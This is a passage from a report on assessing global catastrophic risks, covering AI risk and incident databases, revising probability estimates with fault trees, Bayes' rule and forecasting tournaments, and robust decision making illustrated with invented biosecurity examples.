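MIT has connected the repository to other datasets. One classifies measures for reducing AI risks. Another, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), matches more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents to the repository's categories. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool for exploring them together. A user could look for a risk that appears in many frameworks but in few laws. Such a gap would only be a reason to investigate, because a law can mention a risk without reducing it, and a general law may cover a risk it never names.

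The AI Incident Tracker is the dataset closest to real events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how the tracker uses a language model to classify about 1,600 incidents by cause, domain and severity. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Assessors can use the tracker to compare predicted harms with reported ones.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two human experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The experts agreed least on severity, which matters most for catastrophic risk. Their agreement on it was 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Several models scored at least as high when compared with the experts' final joint decision.

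The models did worse on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model reached the human standard on all five classifications. But they had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. They plan a larger study that includes incidents set aside for testing.

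Incident counts depend heavily on who is looking for incidents. AI Incident Database (2026) reports 109 additions between February and April 2026, some of them older cases found by searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 additions between May and July. This 36% rise does not show that AI caused more harm in the later period, because the delay between an event and its entry varies considerably. To estimate a trend, assessors would need to sort incidents by event date and allow for recent ones not yet entered. Public reports also omit whatever companies do not disclose.

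### What a checkable entry looks like

These projects suggest what a database for risk assessors should record. The example below uses METR's estimate of how fast AI capabilities grow, which changed between 2025 and 2026. The assessors' votes are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles about every seven months |
| Source | METR's 2025 paper, with a quotation and page number |
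| History | Date added, database version, editor's name and every later change |
| Judgements | Two assessors accept the claim; one objects that most of the tasks involve software |
| Status | Superseded in November 2026 by an estimate of 3.6 months |
| Used in | A list of the risk estimates that rely on this figure |

The source field lets a reader check a claim without repeating the search, and MIT's quotations and page numbers are a good example. The history should also name the software that screened or classified an entry, with its version and instructions, because two runs of the same language model can produce different results. Every total on a website should come directly from the dated version it describes, which would have prevented the two different figures in MIT's announcement.

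The record should have a separate field for disagreement because a single score can hide it. Shackelford and colleagues rank papers by votes for relevance minus votes against. A paper with five votes each way gets the same score as one with a single vote each way, although the first is a real controversy and the second may be one person's mistake. Showing both vote counts would reveal the difference with almost no extra work.

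Editors should mark old entries as out of date but keep them in the database. If an editor deleted the seven-month estimate, nobody could later work out why a 2025 assessment had expected slower progress. The list of estimates that rely on an entry allows the database to notify the people who used a figure when it changes, so that they can revise their work. Keeping that list accurate would take discipline, and assessors would probably do it only for the few dozen figures that matter most.

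If an institution stops maintaining its data or bibliography, an open licence lets another institution with a copy continue from the last version. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which owned one of the earlier bibliographies that Shackelford and colleagues listed, has since closed. MIT's data generally come with a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit, and CSER lets users download its bibliography.

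Upkeep also needs funding. A charitable grant supported the creation of TERRA, and volunteers did much of the work. At MIT, one person extracts and classifies the risks for each update, although the team discusses difficult cases. Slattery and colleagues say that having two people extract and classify risks independently would reduce errors, and that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. Funders tend to prefer new databases to updates of old ones, so a grant for a living database should pay for several years of editing and regular checks of a random sample of entries.

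### How much should be public?

Open publication let readers see that TERRA's three settings imply different totals and that MIT's version counts do not add up. It also let Jehn and colleagues compare their results with TERRA's. If a database were secret, only the few people with access could make such checks, and they might have reasons not to.

Mistakes can persist even in published assessments. Britain published its influenza-based pandemic scenario in seven editions of its risk register before replacing it. Secrecy makes correction harder still. Outsiders can dispute a scenario in the public register, but they cannot check the full reasoning behind it because that stays in the classified assessment.

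Secrecy is easiest to justify for information about specific weaknesses, such as a list of dangerous DNA sequences that commercial screening fails to detect. It is harder to justify for TERRA, which lists papers that anyone can already find, or for an MIT category such as "weapon development", which would not help an attacker. Even a collection of published facts can be dangerous if finding and combining them was the hard part, though AI tools that search the literature are probably making that work easier.

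A reasonable test for publishing a detail is to ask how much it would help an attacker and whether readers need it to check the assessment. In the DNA example, the public entry could state that specialists had found a serious gap in screening, when they tested it, how many agreed and whether a repair was under way. The sequences would go into a restricted file. Policymakers would know enough to demand a repair, and an attacker would learn only that a gap existed, though even that could help them.

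Restricted files need checking too, so reviewers from outside the organisation should have access to them. The public database should show how many entries have restricted details and when each restriction is due for review. The editors can also publish a digital fingerprint of a file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An auditor could use it years later to confirm that nobody had rewritten the evidence.

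How long a restriction should last depends on the hazard. A software flaw is usually much less useful to attackers once users have installed the fix, so editors can release the details fairly soon. A method for making a virus more contagious may stay dangerous for decades, and some files describing such methods may have to remain closed indefinitely.

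## How are probability estimates revised when evidence is scarce?

When an entry in a living database changes, someone still has to decide how much to change the risk estimates that relied on it. Because there are almost no past catastrophes to count, most published probabilities are degrees of belief. Revising these judgements is much easier if the people who made them wrote down each part of their reasoning.

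### Ten methods and how they cope with a new fact

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and evaluated ten methods. They rated each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness, and accessibility (how easily a small research group could apply it). They did not rate how easily estimates can be revised, so the last column of the table below is a judgement based on their descriptions.

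| Method | Rigour | Accessibility | When one fact changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments | Very low | High | Little to revise, because few facts go in |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | High | Replace one number and recalculate |
| Fault trees | Medium | Medium | Easy if the fact affects only one step |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | Low | Easy once built, and related steps change too |
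| Adapted large models, such as climate models | High | Very low | Possible for the specialists who run them |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | High | Quick for that person, hard for anyone else |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Medium | Needs a new survey |
| Surveys weighted by a measure of reliability | Low to medium | Low | Needs a new survey and perhaps new weights |
| Structured expert elicitation | High to medium | Low | Needs a new round, but recorded reasons show what to ask |
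| Prediction markets | Medium | Medium | Prices move by themselves, but a bet on extinction can't pay out |

The best-known abstract argument is that people alive today are unlikely to be among the first few per cent of all humans who will ever live. One version gives a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. No discovery about viruses or AI would change that figure, so it can serve only as a starting point.

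Probability estimates are most commonly based on opinion. Nearly half of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to data or a model, including every source on AI. If an expert puts a risk at 10% without giving reasons, nobody else can work out what the figure should be after a new experiment. Asking the expert again is of limited help. In a study of sea-level rise, researchers asked experts the same question two years apart without letting them consult their first answers. A changed answer could mean that an expert had learned something or had been guessing both times.

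Assessors who update a survey's median estimate of the probability that superintelligence will arrive can't simply multiply it by the median estimate that superintelligence would then cause extinction to get a new estimate of the extinction risk. The product of the two medians can differ substantially from the same group's median estimate of extinction from superintelligence.

### Changing one step of a fault tree

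A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, the assessor multiplies their probabilities. Suppose that a hostile group can cause a global catastrophe with an engineered pathogen only if it obtains a workable design (probability 0.2), then makes and releases the pathogen (0.3), and the outbreak then escapes control worldwide (0.05). These numbers are invented. The chance of all three is

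0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

If a new AI tool makes the design step easier and specialists raise its probability to 0.6, the result becomes

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

The estimated risk triples without any change to the assumptions about hospitals or air travel. A critic who thinks 0.6 is too high can use 0.4 instead, which gives a risk of 0.6%.

Sometimes any one of several events would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a laboratory accident could also cause it, with an independent probability of 0.2%, the AI tool raises the total probability from 0.5% to 1.1%. The total slightly more than doubles, because the tool does not affect the probability of an accident.

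A fault tree works less well when one change affects several steps. The same tool might help the group make the pathogen as well as design it. If the probability of the second step also rose, from 0.3 to 0.45, the probability of the first route would be 1.35%, but an assessor who updated only the design step would estimate 0.9%. A Bayesian network avoids this error by recording how events affect each other, so a change in one updates the rest. Building one takes much more work, because the assessor needs a probability for every link. In 2020, Beard and colleagues knew of no case where researchers had applied one directly to existential risk.

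An estimate can use clear arithmetic and still rest on unreliable inputs. Two published estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both used the same simple model of a laboratory infection combined with a failure of biosecurity.

If each of the three probabilities above could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, all three are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, so a factor of about 3.3 is more realistic. The uncertainty is then about as large as the revision. But the second and third steps cancel out when the assessor compares the new result with the old one, so the tripling depends only on the design step and is much more reliable than the figure of 0.9%.

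*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If later tests found a rise of only 5 points, an assessor could rerun the model with that number.

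### How far should one piece of evidence move an estimate?

Some evidence bears on the whole danger and not on a single step. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not).

A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. If new evidence is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 5 to 99. That is a probability of 5 ÷ 104, or about 4.8%. The estimate almost quintuples, but the danger is still unlikely.

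The initial estimate often matters more than the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would raise the first estimate to 56% and the second to 0.6%. To raise the sceptics' estimate to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the danger is real.

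The institute asked both groups to look for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is a good use of Bayes' rule even if nobody trusts the exact numbers, because the groups have to say what would count as evidence before they know which side it will favour.

Assessors have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two newspapers report one experiment and an assessor treats the reports as independent, evidence that should multiply the odds by 5 multiplies them by 25, and a 1% estimate rises to about 20% instead of about 5%.

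The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes surveys of forecasters before and after the results of a randomised trial that tested whether language models help people do laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 12% of participants using only the internet to succeed at three core tasks, and 27% of those with a language model. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

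A slight revision seems right, because the trial tested models from mid-2025, the forecast was about 2028, and other evidence pointed the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median of 421 survey respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. An assessor who used only the trial or only the rating would have revised the estimate too much.

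Experts can also estimate in advance how much a risk would change if a technology advanced. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If models reach all of these capabilities, assessors can start from the 1.5% figure, although the specialists might give a different estimate by then.

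### What quiet years show

People often take comfort from the fact that a catastrophe has not happened yet. Suppose one assessor puts an annual risk at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of a quiet year is 99% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, so each quiet year shifts the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of only 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009. The number of quiet years needed to shift the odds threefold is

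ln 3 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 121.

Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely would still give the higher one a 25% chance after 121 years without a catastrophe. The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war shift the odds toward the lower estimate by a factor of about two, and four years of capable AI models without a catastrophe shift them by less than 4%. A single catastrophe would shift the odds tenfold toward the higher estimate.

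Even this overstates what assessors can learn when the risk is changing, because years without a catastrophe under older technology are weak evidence about the next year with newer technology. Human extinction would also leave nobody to look back on it, so people would see an unbroken record of survival whether the risk had been high or low.

Near misses provide more data. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a 0.4% chance of happening in any year. A century would pass without a strike about two times in three, so an assessor who looked only at strikes would probably underestimate the danger. Asteroids of the same size pass close to the Earth more often than they hit it, so counting those passes gives a better estimate. Researchers have used nuclear near misses in a similar way, though judging how close a crisis came to war is far harder than measuring an asteroid's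 path.

### The tournament of 2022

Since events rarely test these estimates, researchers have tried to learn from the people who make them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on questions about the next year or two. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in groups, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. It calls the results the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes but warns that they may still be wrong.

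The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Few participants changed their minds, despite the financial incentives. Some later blamed the format, in which a reply to a written comment could take more than a week.

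The specialists were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement pays unusual attention to extinction risks, so the 6% figure may partly reflect who agreed to take part.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%.

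The four results probably favour the specialists' view of AI progress by a factor in the low single figures. Bayes' rule would give a factor of about 65 if the results were independent, but they are far from independent because faster progress in language models explains all of them. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

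Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit simple rules. Even so, an assessor should probably start by extending the trend and depart from it only for good reasons.

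### Later panels and the speed of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Asking the same people a question again shows how fast they revise their estimates. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters again rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed about half of the gap between the groups.

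Other forecasts in the same survey were almost out of date before it closed. Experts forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a stricter version of METR's measure of task length. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened in 18 days.

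This was part of a wider pattern of underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September 2026.

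Progress in research mathematics surprised forecasters even more. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

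Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so the essay's sample is not neutral, and the pattern has exceptions. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey, most of whom expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2040, were nearly right on some measures. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated AI's performance on one programming test and underestimated it on one cybersecurity test. They were much further off on revenue and public opinion, predicting $16 billion in annualised revenue for three AI companies that reached $30.4 billion, and expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. As most forecasters had expected, AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP.

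Todd attributes the errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 Todd had switched to the faster trend, and the later forecasts were more accurate. To reduce such errors, an assessor could record both trends and the weight given to each, then shift the weights as results arrive.

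AI systems may soon do much of this routine updating. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A panel of people takes weeks to revise a hundred estimates, while an AI forecaster could revise them daily. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that when researchers tested AI about a year earlier, it did significantly worse on "if this, then that" questions, which risk assessment depends on. AI forecasters, like human ones, are also weak at forecasting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

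### Nobody has tested accuracy on catastrophe

In the tournament, participants who did well on the 38 short-range questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly, and the correlations were all close to zero. This gives little support for trusting someone's catastrophe estimates because they were right about AI progress.

Waiting for the outcome will not settle which estimate is better either. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction over the specialists' 6% by a factor of only 1.05 (0.99 ÷ 0.94), and if it does not, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

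Forecasting success in other fields is only weak evidence of accuracy on catastrophic risk. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million forecasts, which generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Capability is also only one part of the risk. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who have forecast AI capabilities well have a worse record on politics, the economy and culture, which increasingly determine how AI will turn out. Someone could correctly predict when AI will be able to design a pathogen and still be wrong about whether governments will control access to it.

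As a substitute for waiting for outcomes, the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The best predictors gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, but it is unclear whether skill at predicting opinions carries over to forecasting the year 2100. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, including how many international health emergencies cause at least 10,000 deaths. The results will test forecasts made over eight years and about events closer to real disasters.

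### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A common objection is that a figure such as 0.9% makes a guess look like a measurement, and there is good evidence for this. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in terms of odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude, equivalent to a drop from 5% to 1 in 20 million. One of the institute's staff thought that the wording would affect specialists and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this.

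Published figures can also contradict one another. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites an annual extinction risk from asteroids and comets of about 1 in 100 million, which is ten times the upper limit it cites for all natural causes together, about 1 in a billion.

Defenders of numbers reply that an assessor who refuses to give one still makes the same judgement without stating it. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) compares actions by how much each reduces the probability of catastrophe per dollar spent. Suppose a $1 billion vaccine programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a $50 million screening programme would lower it by 0.01 points. Screening would then reduce the risk twice as much per dollar. A minister who chooses the vaccines on grounds of cost-effectiveness must think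 that one of those figures is wrong, even if nobody has written them down. The contradiction over asteroids was also noticed only because the researchers had published numbers, and it would have stayed hidden if they had called both risks "very low".

The reply is right about hidden judgements, but it does not show that any particular number is good enough to use. Baum (2020) warns in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the flaws in quick estimates are easy to overlook, and that good risk analysis includes knowing when a careful estimate is worth the effort. Beard and colleagues found that experts often gave a precise figure and then hedged it with vague language, which leaves readers without a range or a reason. They prefer the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's practice of reporting how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are.

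An assessor can also check whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If the pathogen risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 8% and the screening programme is worth its cost at both ends, the government can go ahead without a better estimate. If the programme is worth its cost in only part of that range, adding decimal places to the estimate will not help, and the assessor may do better with methods that don't need probabilities.

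## What can an assessment offer when probabilities cannot be trusted?

An assessor without trustworthy probabilities can still work out the conditions under which a plan would fail. Researchers call uncertainty "deep" when experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an influential scale of uncertainty. At the shallow end, statistics describe a risk such as asteroid impacts well enough. Further down, people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. At the bottom, they don't know which outcomes they have left out. In its American assessment, RAND called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain.

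Decision makers can rule out some options without probabilities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains that they should first discard an option if another does at least as well in every possible future and better in at least one. Almost nobody disputes this step, but it usually leaves several options, and there is no single best way to choose among them because each does best in a different future.

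### Testing a plan across many futures

In robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. They build a computer model of the problem, run each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. A robust plan does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

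Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. Robalino and Lempert used a search program to select 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a much larger set. For each combination, they measured a policy's regret, or how much worse it did than the best policy under those assumptions. Combining the tax with a subsidy was better than the tax alone if serious climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately likely. People who disagreed about the exact odds could therefore still agree on the policy.

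The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states later used the method to plan water supplies from the Colorado River. They tested current management in 23,508 futures. Supplies to the lower basin were at risk when the river's flow averaged less than about 18.5 billion cubic metres a year over the long term and less than 16 billion during an eight-year drought. Water managers can measure both quantities, so they also learned from the analysis what to monitor.

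*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments have yet to apply this approach seriously to AI, although defence planners and Dutch flood engineers have used it for years. According to the paper, Britain's classified risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. A likelihood cut-off is hard to apply to a new technology because officials must first estimate the risk's probability.

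### Three biosecurity policies in four futures

Suppose a government is choosing among three policies against engineered pathogens. It could do no more than monitor the technology, join other countries in screening orders for synthetic DNA, or build national defences such as vaccine factories and stockpiles of protective equipment. Biotechnology may advance slowly or fast, and the major powers may be cooperative or hostile.

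The table gives the loss in each future in billions of dollars, including the cost of the policy and the expected damage from outbreaks. All the numbers are invented. The figures in brackets are regrets:

regret = loss under this policy − smallest loss under any policy in the same future.

| Policy | Slow, cooperative | Slow, hostile | Fast, cooperative | Fast, hostile | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
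| Monitoring only | 10 (0) | 30 (0) | 90 (60) | 160 (80) | 80 |
| Shared screening | 20 (10) | 45 (15) | 30 (0) | 110 (30) | **30** |
| National defences | 70 (60) | 70 (40) | 75 (45) | 80 (0) | 60 |

A government following the minimax regret rule would choose shared screening, because it has the smallest worst regret. A government that looked only at the worst possible loss would choose national defences, because they never cost more than $80 billion, while screening could cost $110 billion. It would then pay $60 billion more than necessary if technology advanced slowly and the powers cooperated.

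If a major supplier of synthetic DNA left the screening agreement, the government could rule out the two cooperative futures. Screening would still have the smaller worst regret, $30 billion against $40 billion for national defences, so the withdrawal alone would not justify switching. If tests then showed that biotechnology was also advancing fast, national defences would be better by $30 billion, and the two findings together would justify switching.

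The government may have to decide before the second sign is clear. Let *q* be the chance of fast technology once the powers are hostile. Screening and national defences have the same expected loss when

45(1 − *q*) + 110*q* = 70(1 − *q*) + 80*q*,

which gives *q* ≈ 45%. Experts who put the chance at 10% and 40% disagree by a factor of four, but neither estimate supports national defences. Experts at 40% and 50% are much closer together, yet their disagreement matters more. An assessor can use this result to decide which estimates deserve further work.

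### Deciding in advance when to change course

An adaptive pathway sets out which action will follow which observed sign. In the example, the government could begin with shared screening. If a major supplier left the agreement, it could choose factory sites and negotiate contracts, and if biotechnology then sped up, it could build the factories. It would have to start building early enough to finish before the defences are needed, because the table assumes they will be ready by then.

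*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames Estuary, shows how to find the latest safe date for a decision. Planners project when an indicator such as sea level will reach the point at which new defences are needed. They subtract the time it takes to plan and build them, then move the date earlier to allow for uncertainty in the projection.

The Thames plan has already had one full revision. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought forward the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. The earlier decision leaves 30 years to plan and build whatever must be operating by 2070. For defences downstream, the agency raised the planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15. A pathway can therefore need revision because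 the response will take longer than expected, even if the hazard has not changed.

According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. That pace suits a slowly rising sea, but it would be far too slow for AI. Suppose a danger would arise when AI models could handle tasks eight times as long as they can now. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach that level in about 11 months. If the vaccine factory needed to counter the danger takes 18 months to build, the government should have started seven months ago. Task length would grow 32-fold during construction, so the government would need to start building when models reached about one thirty-second of the dangerous level. The danger would look remote then, and many people would probably call the factory a waste of money.

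### When politics changes several risks at once

A war between major powers would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. It could also interrupt the supply of vaccine ingredients, discourage countries from reporting outbreaks, and lead AI developers to skip safety tests to stay ahead. Rivalry without war could have some of the same effects. A few risks might fall, for example if governments restricted exports of dangerous laboratory equipment or if less travel slowed the spread of a disease.

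The collapse of an agreement can also remove the evidence that assessors need. If inspectors have to leave a country, its weapons programme may grow while outsiders know less about it. An assessor who sees no new evidence of danger should not conclude that nothing has changed.

An assessment that treats each hazard separately can miss these connections. Suppose that over ten years the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 1% if the powers cooperate and 5% if they are hostile, while the chance of an engineered pandemic is 2% and 6% respectively. If cooperation and hostility are equally likely, the averages are 3% and 4%. Multiplying them gives a 0.12% chance of both catastrophes. The correct figure is 0.16%, a third higher, because hostility raises both risks. It would be higher still if either catastrophe made the other more likely.

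The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3% in the cooperative future and 10.7% in the hostile one. An assessment that published only the average, 6.8%, would not describe either future. If it published both figures and the political assumption behind each, readers could switch to the higher figure as soon as relations broke down, without waiting for the next edition.

Assumption-based planning, one of the methods from which robust decision making grew, offers a way to find the assumptions that matter. Planners look for "load-bearing" assumptions, whose failure would make the whole plan fail. A global catastrophic risk assessment could include a short list like this one:

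| Political assumption | What depends on it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers keep their emergency communication lines open | Chance that a false alarm leads to war | A government stops answering test calls |
| Countries report unusual outbreaks quickly | Time available to contain a pandemic | A laboratory abroad finds an outbreak that the country concealed |
| All major suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA | Chance that an attacker obtains a pathogen | A supplier country leaves the agreement |
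| Governments share warnings about dangerous AI capabilities | Time available to prepare safeguards | A government withholds test results that it used to share |

Each sign should be one that people on both sides of a political argument would recognise. "Relations deteriorate" is too vague, since officials could argue for months about whether it had happened. Governments may also be reluctant to publish a list that implies an ally could break its promises. Neutral wording such as "all major suppliers take part" helps because it states the assumption without accusing anybody.

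### Scenario planning and role-play

Political reactions are hard to model, so planners often explore them through scenario planning, in which they write detailed accounts of a few possible futures and work out what their organisation would do in each. Mogensen and Thorstad note that one guide recommends two or three scenarios, to keep the work manageable. With so few, the choice of scenarios matters a great deal.

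*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to build scenarios, including ones in which AI advances very quickly, rather than planning around a single predicted date. It also pairs the scenarios with observable signs. If AI systems automated more than half of AI research, for instance, planners would need to revise scenarios that assume slower progress. Disagreement among forecasters is useful here, because planners can test a plan against both an early date and a late one.

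Shahar Avin's survey *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* covers methods ranging from novels and films to specialist studies and exercises that involve several disciplines and the public. Avin concludes that no method can reliably predict the future of AI, but that several can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing those futures. He calls for more role-play based on data and realistic scenarios.

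In a role-play exercise, participants act as governments, companies or other organisations and respond to one another's moves. This is useful for testing political assumptions because a participant can reject an agreement that a scenario writer might take for granted. The results still depend on who takes part, and people playing a foreign government may reproduce their own country's stereotypes of it.

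Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox tested a game about AI at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants (*Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, 2020). Their preliminary findings suggest that role-play is promising for exploring possible futures and training people to recognise strategic mistakes. But the designers were judging their own game, and people can learn a lot from an exercise without making better decisions afterwards. A stronger test would randomly assign planning teams to play the game or spend the same time in ordinary discussion, then have judges compare the plans without knowing which teams had played.

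The evidence on robust decision making has a similar gap, because the method is too new for anyone to have observed the long-run results of decisions made with it. The evaluations that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss instead examine how people use and perceive its tools. Traditional forecasting has often failed under deep uncertainty, but that does not show that robust decision making works better.

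### Who chooses the futures?

Critics object that these methods replace arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of scenarios. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give an example from Britain's electricity system. In 2015, National Grid used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, but the two most extreme alone determined its recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

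The biosecurity example is just as sensitive. Suppose an analyst adds a fifth future, a more severe version of the fast, hostile one, with losses of $250 billion under monitoring, $180 billion under screening and $100 billion under national defences. The worst regret for screening rises from $30 billion to $80 billion, while the worst regret for national defences stays at $60 billion, so adding this one future makes national defences the preferred option.

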